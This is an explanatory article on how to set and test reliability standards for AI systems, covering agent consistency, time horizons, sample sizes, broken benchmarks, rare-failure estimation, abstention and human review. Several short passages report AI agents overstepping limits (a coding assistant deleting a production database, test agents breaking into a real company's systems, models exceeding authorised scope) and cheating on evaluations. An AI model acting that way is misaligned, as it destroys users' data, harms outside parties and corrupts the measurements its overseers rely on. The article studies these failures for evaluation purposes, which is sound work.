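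Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate than older models' was, especially for Anthropic's Claude models. But on GAIA, their confidence was no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for deciding which results to trust. A clinic that planned to check only the bookings its agent was unsure about would therefore need to test whether those were the ones the agent tended to get wrong.

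The most recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score but exclude safety, because an average can hide a rare disaster. If an agent scores 0.80 on each of those three dimensions and does catastrophic harm in 1% of its tasks, its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99, and including it would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

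This reasoning also counts against their safety score, which is based on the frequency of violations multiplied by their average severity. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits one in 4% of its tasks also scores 0.99. A buyer should ask for the number of violations at each level of severity.

The main finding depends partly on how the study defines consistency. It scores the consistency of outcomes as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that never solves a task scores 1 on it for perfect consistency. If the next version solves the task half the time, the score falls to 0, although the new version is more useful. Some of the lag between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail. Pass^*k* doesn't have this problem, since it never falls when an agent's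 success rate on a task rises. The results for reworded requests and for confidence don't rely on this formula, so they are stronger evidence that accuracy isn't enough.

The study has other limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs that agents do, and with 26 tasks, a single task is worth almost 4 percentage points. The researchers used only one set of supporting software per benchmark. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They argue that their metrics could have warned of real failures, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions, but they didn't test those products.

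They also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, but think current models are too far from that for it to matter. That is fair for the tasks they tested. But the objection may already be correct for a simple enough job, because an agent that succeeds on 99.9% of tasks has a pass^8 of at least 99.2%, however its failures are spread. Consistency also isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming agent that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

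### How the success level changes the picture

METR's time horizons are probably the best-known measure of what agents can do, and they depend heavily on the success rate chosen. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, not the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter.

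An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but extending a curve of the same shape through 16 and 3 hours would give about 27 minutes at 95% success and about 4 minutes at 99%. These rough estimates show why an agent that can complete some 16-hour tasks may not be reliable enough to do five-minute tasks unsupervised.

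In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. He is right that nobody should use it as a standard for deployment. The graph can still show how fast abilities are growing, and METR expects horizons at higher success levels to follow a similar trend. Nobody can check that yet because, according to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

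The definition of success matters as much as the level. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours when it counted runs in which the model had cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours. For a buyer, cheating is a failure, because a program that passes its tests by cheating doesn't do the job. The two higher figures also exceed 16 hours, above which METR considered measurements with that set of tasks unreliable.

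Even the lower horizons are approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that changing the analysis hardly changed the estimated speed of progress. But if METR's estimates of human working times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A three-hour horizon could then be anything from about 1.3 to 7 hours. Setting a standard requires knowing the horizon's level, which is less certain than the trend that forecasters mostly need. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

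Results from ordinary work are far lower than those from METR's benchmark. Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research staff's use of AI. The AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted for impossible or ambiguous requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Naam plausibly attributes much of the rest to real work being messier than a benchmark with automatic scoring.

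*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

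A company can use a time horizon to rule out tasks that are clearly too long for an agent at the success level the company needs. Almost all of METR's horizon tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the company can't use a horizon to approve an agent for booking appointments.

### Limits on severe and unauthorised acts

A success target counts all failures equally, so an agent that leaves a patient's referral unfinished scores the same as one that cancels another patient's surgery while handling the referral. If an agent can do serious damage, the standard should combine a success target with a separate limit on each kind of severe or unauthorised act.

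The tolerable error rate sets the limit on how often an agent may commit a severe act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic's agent handles 20,000 referrals a year and that one wrongful cancellation in 20 leads to serious harm. If the clinic tolerates one such harm in ten years, the tolerable rate is 0.1 / (20,000 × 0.05), or one wrongful cancellation in 10,000 referrals. A success target of 95% allows 1,000 failures a year, but only two of them may be wrongful cancellations.

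An unauthorised act should count against an agent even if it causes no harm and the task succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that changes a booking without checking the caller's identity. The caller happens to be the right person, so nobody is harmed, but a thief who guessed a booking number could have got the booking changed in the same way.

A success target can reward an agent for breaking the rules unless the standard separately limits rule-breaking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Under a standard based only on the final score, this could have counted as a success.

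OpenAI later built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its public safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is the right behaviour to measure, but a test based on a known incident may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

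*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that companies set the minimum acceptable results before testing starts and report each metric separately instead of combining them. It also counts prohibited actions that the agent attempted but other software blocked. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it shows what the agent would do if the block failed.

For the clinic's agent, the standard might be as follows, with invented limits.

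| What the clinic counts | Limit |
|---|---|
| Referrals that the agent completes correctly | At least 95 in 100 |
| Test referrals that it completes correctly eight times out of eight | At least 90 in 100 |
| Referrals in which it cancels the wrong patient's appointment | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Attempts to open the record of a patient who isn't on its list | None; other software blocks them, and staff investigate each one |

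The clinic should enforce the strictest limits, where possible, by restricting what the agent can do. If the agent's login opens only the records on its list, patients' privacy depends on a simple access rule that engineers can check. Cancellations are harder to restrict, because the agent needs to make some to do its job. The clinic could let it move an appointment but not delete one, so that staff can reverse a mistake.

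## How much testing shows that a standard is met

To show that its booking agent wrongly cancels at most one appointment in 10,000 referrals, the clinic would need about 30,000 test referrals with no wrongful cancellations. The agent handles 20,000 referrals a year, so the test would take eighteen months. For much stricter limits, no feasible amount of testing is enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of cases, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers usually ask for 95% confidence, which means that a system exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

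*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Conversely, *n* cases without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Highest failure rate allowed | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion per hour | About 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years |

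Only people with melanoma count as trials when testing a limit on missed melanomas. If the screening programme requires a sensitivity of 95%, it needs 59 melanomas with no misses to show this. At a prevalence of 1%, it has to test about 5,900 people to find that many. Twelve melanomas with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%.

A test that allows no misses needs the fewest melanomas, but it rejects many good tools. A tool that finds 99% of melanomas has only a 55% chance of finding 59 in a row. If the programme allows one miss, it needs 93 melanomas, and the same tool passes 76% of the time. With 208 melanomas and five misses allowed, the tool passes 98% of the time, but the programme has to test about 20,800 people.

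The programme must choose one of these plans before the test starts. If it plans for 59 melanomas but extends the test to 93 if the tool misses one, a tool that misses exactly 5% of melanomas has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

In the PROVE-AI study, the algorithm found 92 of 95 melanomas (97%), above the 95% sensitivity its researchers aimed for. By the same method, that result supports only the claim that sensitivity is at least about 92%, so it can't confirm that the algorithm meets the target.

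The chance that a tool that passes is good enough depends partly on how many poor tools enter the test, so 95% confidence doesn't mean that this chance is 95%. If 100 vendors each submit a tool that misses 5% of melanomas, about five of the tools will pass the 59-melanoma test by luck.

The film company hardly has to consider how much testing it needs, because its limit is 5 failed evenings in 100 and its logs already record the outcomes of millions of viewers' evenings a month.

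### Driving deaths and one in a billion

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

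The amount of testing needed depends on the confidence required. Kalra and Paddock mention that carmakers sometimes use 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 64 million. At the original confidence level, a single death during the test would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, Waymo, had reached 271.3 million by June 2026. Such distances are now achievable, but Waymo covered most of them after opening its service to the public. It also updated its software during that time, so the same system didn't drive all those miles. Kalra and Paddock were right that test drives couldn't establish a system's death rate before release.

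Limits of one failure in a billion are far harder to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

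Engineers have tried to get around this by extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. In one experiment, programmers removed bugs one at a time, and the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

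Another approach is to have three teams write the program separately and use the result that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, failures coincided much more often than they would have if they were independent. To rule out rare joint failures, testers would have to look for them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

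Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A program that gets one input a day, but needs only a tenth of a second to process it, could in theory meet the same target after 1.3 years of testing. The lesion tool doesn't qualify, even though a computer can assess thousands of photographs a minute, because someone also has to establish the right answer for each photograph, and that takes a biopsy or months of follow-up.

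Their argument is about what testing can show, so a program may be that reliable even though no test could confirm it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a clinic tests its tool on 300 photographs of melanomas and finds no misses, which suggests a miss rate below 1%. If the photographs come from only 60 patients, five from each, and the tool tends to get all five right or all five wrong, the clinic effectively has 60 trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%.

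The test cases also have to resemble those the tool is used on. If a fifth of real melanomas are a subtle kind that the test left out, and the tool misses half of those, its true miss rate is at least 10%. It could still get a perfect score on 59 test melanomas, or on 59,000. Collecting more cases from the same source would tighten the bound on the miss rate but wouldn't correct for the omission.

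Setting a separate limit for each group requires much more testing. The lesion tool's standard allows at most 3 misses per 100 melanomas in any skin-tone group, and showing that the tool meets it takes 99 melanomas without a miss in each group. NICE heard that Black and Asian patients account for 0.5% of all skin cancers. If their share of British melanomas is as small, a study that took patients as they came would need about 20,000 melanomas to include 99 of theirs. The developer has to recruit such patients deliberately, probably from several countries. Delzer and Bender's validation groups of two images could support almost no claim, because two right answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 78%.

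Testing many groups also creates more chances for a lucky result. If a tool misses 5% of melanomas in every group and its vendor tests it on 59 melanomas in each of 20 groups, there is a 63% chance that at least one group will have no misses. The vendor could then advertise the tool for that group. Requiring every group to pass prevents this, but with samples this small it also rejects good tools. A tool that finds 99% of melanomas in every group has only a 3% chance of passing in all six groups if each has 59 melanomas and no misses are allowed. With 208 melanomas and up to five misses allowed per group, its chance of passing in all six rises to 89%.

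A developer who tries many versions of a tool on the same test and submits the one that scores highest gets a similar advantage from luck. The clinic should therefore run the final test once, on cases the developer has never used. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme that offers independent evaluations on hidden data.

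### When the answer key is wrong

If 1% of a test's labels are wrong, even a perfect tool has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a recorded failure. Wrong labels can also hide failures, because a wrong answer may be marked correct. Two well-known tests of AI programming had both problems.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. The model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden automatic tests then check. Three experts had checked each problem before its release, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems the company audited. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had left out.

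About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether the leading models still had much room to improve.

Scores on some problems were also too high. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems, so they had probably seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The audit covered only problems that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that were too strict than too lenient.

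OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, and retracted that advice later in 2026. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and a separate review by software engineers classed 34.1% as broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score between 66% and 73%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken tasks. Some tasks had checks so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

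These scores could still show that models were improving, but not that a model met a limit of, say, 10% failures. To test whether a model meets such a limit, experts should recheck every failure and a random sample of the successes, because correcting only the failures can only raise the score.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Even with a perfect answer key, a score can refer to two different things. NIST's *New Report*, the 2026 announcement of its publication AI 800-3, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalised accuracy as performance on the wider population of similar questions.

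Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions 50 times each, and always gets the same 90 right and the other ten wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 90%, with almost no uncertainty, because another run would give the same result. But the 5,000 answers don't count as 5,000 independent trials, and a different 100 questions might have included more or fewer that the model can't answer, so its generalised accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

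NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual confidence interval, based on the spread of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times can make the estimate of generalised accuracy more precise by averaging out the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't replace new questions.

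NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI system's ability together. On data from 22 language models, it often gave narrower intervals than the usual methods, but it relies on more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on puzzles about simple tables and judging whether logical arguments were valid, but their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table puzzles.

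A clinic choosing a tool needs the generalised figure because its patients won't be the ones in the test. Even that figure applies only to cases similar to those in the test.

### Reaching rarer failures

Testers can find rare failures faster by looking where they are likely, as long as they correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this idea, called importance sampling, to harmful answers from language models. They alter a model's internal activity to make a less safe version, collect its answers and weight each one by

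(probability that the original model gives this answer) / (probability that the altered model gives it).

Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each one. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 50 / (500 × 1,000), or one in 10,000. Finding one harmful answer by sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers on average.

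Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched these results with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside buyer usually can't use it. It also works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the altered model almost never gives a certain kind of harmful answer, the sample could miss it, and the estimate would then be too low with no sign of the error. Small changes in wording sometimes changed the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request is a poor guide to the risk from another.

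Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate across requests. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. In their model, the negative logarithm of this highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in requests.

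For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 triggers the behaviour once in a million tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 triggers it once in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches about −2.7 at 10,000 requests and −1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore trigger the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although a test of 1,000 requests would probably not have shown it.

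When Jones and colleagues used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the riskiest request, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble but not to certify that the risk is below a limit, because the true rate could easily be one in 2,000 when the forecast is one in 20,000. The forecasts also depend on a line fitted to only the ten riskiest requests in the test, and the method assumes that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which would not hold for an attacker who keeps adapting his requests.

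Evidence about a system's design can reduce how much testing is needed. Suppose the clinic's agent has a login that lets it move appointments but not delete them. Engineers can confirm this in an afternoon by checking the login's permissions, so the clinic no longer needs 30,000 referrals to show that deletions are rare. It still has to test how often the agent moves the wrong appointment, but staff can reverse that mistake, so a limit of 1%, tested on about 300 referrals, may be enough.

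This works best when the design evidence covers a simple mechanism that someone can inspect completely. Multiplying the failure rates of two neural networks gives much weaker evidence, because it assumes that the networks fail independently, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned about. For driverless cars, the RAND report suggested additional methods, including simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. A simulator can produce millions of near-collisions in a week, but the results apply to real roads only as far as the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

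### A certificate in two stages

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose making such evidence part of regulation. They criticize the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks for requiring acceptable risk without giving a number for it or a way to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest tolerable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. A statistical test then calculates an upper bound on the system's actual failure probability, and the system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

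The test takes an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies with glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the test uses the curve to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. It repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internals.

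On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, this method came within one percentage point of an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. Its formal guarantee holds only when the scores follow a normal distribution, which they often didn't when researchers introduced typing errors into a language model's input. The method's estimates in that experiment were still within 0.2 percentage points. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or inputs outside the declared range, and a material update to the system requires a new test.

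Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measured result. Their test could not realistically show that a system meets this limit. The margin they add comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. Reducing that margin to one in a billion with 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ photographs, or 73 years of testing at a billion photographs a second. The tester would then still have to convert the result from a rate per altered photograph into a rate per hour.

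The bell curve is also least trustworthy for rare failures. If an error requires a score six standard deviations above the average, a normal distribution gives it a probability of about one in a billion. A slightly different curve, Student's t with ten degrees of freedom, gives about one in 38,000. A hundred scores would often be too few to tell the two curves apart. An estimate that is accurate to within one percentage point is good enough for a system that is right 94% of the time, but it can't be used to check a failure rate of one in a billion.

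The test also starts from photographs that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures only how easily small changes make a right answer wrong. A braking system that failed to recognise one pedestrian in 20 in clear conditions could still get an excellent result, so the authority would need a separate limit on such failures.

The first stage is still worth adopting, for the same reason that a buyer should publish its cost ratio before vendors submit results. For moderate limits, the authority could then count failures on fresh, representative cases. Showing that a system meets a 1% limit takes 299 cases with no failures by the rule of three, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000.

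## Using abstention, human review and backups when the model falls short

A clinic that can accept missing only 3% of melanomas may still be able to use a model that misses 5% in tests, because the limit applies to the whole process from photograph to diagnosis, including staff checks of the results. The National Academies committee recommended designing systems that stay safe when the model errs, which requires working out how often the model can be allowed to fail, given the safeguards around it.

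### Dividing a target among the parts

Safety engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an accident. If any one of several failures can cause the accident alone, and each is unlikely, the probability of the accident is roughly the sum of their probabilities. If two failures must occur together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

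*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies this method to an aircraft warning system. As the aircraft taxis, a neural network searches camera images for no-entry signs, and the system alerts the pilots if they approach a restricted area. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failed alert counts as a minor failure, which is allowed up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai uses the fault tree to divide this allowance among the system's parts, and the sign detector's share is 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

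The network itself can be far less accurate. It gets 12 images of each sign, and the detector confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The detector therefore fails only when the network misses 7 or more. If the network misses each image independently with probability *q*, then

chance of missing the sign = the sum, for *i* from 7 to 12, of C(12, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(12 − *i*),

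where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. This equals 2 in 10,000 when *q* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which leaves a margin, since the detector would then miss about one sign in 20,000.

But successive images of the same sign are not independent, because glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. At worst, a network could miss all 12 images of one sign in ten and no images of the others. It would meet the 10% limit per image, yet the detector would miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times its limit. Pai acknowledges the dependence and uses the formula only to set the requirements. Engineers must then test the finished detector on real image sequences. By the rule of three, showing that it meets its limit takes about 15,000 signs without a miss. Pai's calculation also leaves out false alarms, so he considers the current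 requirements too optimistic.

### Letting the model abstain

Abstention means that the system declines to answer and passes the case to a person or a fallback. Usually the model gives each answer a confidence score, and the clinic chooses a cut-off below which a dermatologist takes over. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) defines two quantities for any cut-off:

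coverage = cases the model answers / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases the model answers.

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate on the cases a model answers against the share of cases it answers, for every possible cut-off. For a lesion tool that makes 500 errors in 10,000 cases, the curve might include these points (invented numbers).

| Least certain cases passed to people | Coverage | Errors left | Risk |
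|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 280 | 3.1% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 150 | 1.9% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 40 | 0.8% |

Passing on 2,000 cases removes 350 errors and leaves 150 in 8,000. Picking the 2,000 at random would have removed only about 100 errors and left the risk at 5%. The gain comes entirely from the model being less confident when it is wrong. The clinic should draw a separate curve for missed melanomas, because the tool could have low confidence on harmless moles but high confidence on the cancers it misses.

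If the tool's confidence is calibrated, the clinic can set the cut-off by comparing how bad a wrong answer is with how bad a review is, much like the threshold for referrals. For example, if a wrong answer is as bad as 20 reviews, the tool should answer only when its confidence is above 95%, so that its chance of error is below 1 in 20.

At five minutes each, the 2,000 reviews take about 167 hours a month. These cases are harder than average, since the tool would have got 17.5% of them wrong. If dermatologists get 10% of them wrong, they add 200 errors to the 150 the tool still makes. The whole system then has an error rate of 3.5%, higher than the 1.9% a vendor could quote by leaving out the reviewed cases.

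### Confidence in language models

A language model's confidence can help predict its errors even when the model makes poor use of it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the error rate of Google's Gemma 3 27B fell almost in step with rising confidence. But without instructions about a cut-off, the model tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. A developer could impose a higher cut-off.

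*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on clinical multiple-choice questions with the correct option removed, letting them choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o chose it in 38% of cases, and the newer GPT-5 in only 19%. But GPT-5's average confidence was 69%, against 86% for GPT-4o, so a confidence cut-off might have stopped more of its wrong answers.

Models guess partly because many tests reward it, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns zero, guessing earns 0.25 points on average. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing loses half a point on average, so abstaining is better.

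*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a knowledge test with such a penalty. Scores range from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Only four of the first 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. Fable had the highest accuracy, 67%. If the score is roughly the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered about 24% of the questions wrongly and declined about 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to almost three-quarters of the questions it did not get right.

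A low rate of wrong answers isn't enough either, because a model can achieve it by declining nearly every question. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B did better, declining 92% of the first group and 6% of the second.

Asking a model to check its own answers sometimes helps. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), self-checking reduced the error rate of a small model, Qwen-7B, from 37% to 27% at 80% coverage on science questions. On a test of truthfulness, the error rate fell only from 44% to 40%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that raw confidence can become unreliable when the type of question changes. A confidence cut-off that works at one clinic may therefore fail at another, and a separate novelty detector can only partly make up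 for that.

### Human review

If a person checks the tool's answers,

final miss rate = tool's miss rate × (1 − share of its misses that the reviewer catches).

If a tool misses 5% of cancers and a reviewer catches 80% of those misses, 1% of cancers go undetected. If the reviewer tends to overlook the same cases as the tool and catches only 40%, that rises to 3%. Review also takes a lot of work. In the screening programme, tool A clears 8,420 people, five of whom have melanoma, so a reviewer would have to look at about 1,700 photographs for each miss. The clinic would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

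Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half the doctors, who scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7.

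The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice instead of following bad advice. Errors in half the cases are also far more than a clinic would accept from a tool it had bought. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment with a similar design, but the effect there is too large to explain by the loss of good advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. They rated about 80% correctly when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

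In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered each question alone before they saw the AI's answer and its sources. Seeing these raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Doctors kept it in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a cited source supported the AI's answer, and in 23 of 25 cases otherwise. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Still, having doctors commit to an answer first evidently didn't prevent automation bias here, though it is a common suggestion for doing so.

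Some studies report much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI help in only 0.6% of 5,264 assessments. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those assessments, and pathologists adopted its error in 12 of the 120, or one in ten. The overall figure is low mostly because the model was accurate. A standard for human review should therefore state what share of the tool's errors reviewers catch, not how often review goes wrong across all cases.

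Reviewers are sometimes better at overruling a wrong opinion from software than one from a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision when a wrong first opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Warnings can also improve reviewers' decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors, one group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, produced by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

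Results vary too much for a clinic to take its reviewers' catch rate from the literature, but it can measure the rate by mixing photographs of known melanomas that the tool has cleared into the reviewers' ordinary work. If they catch 40 of 50, the true rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If the tool misses 5% of melanomas, that means 0.5% to 1.7% of all melanomas get past both the tool and the reviewers.

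### Backups that fail together

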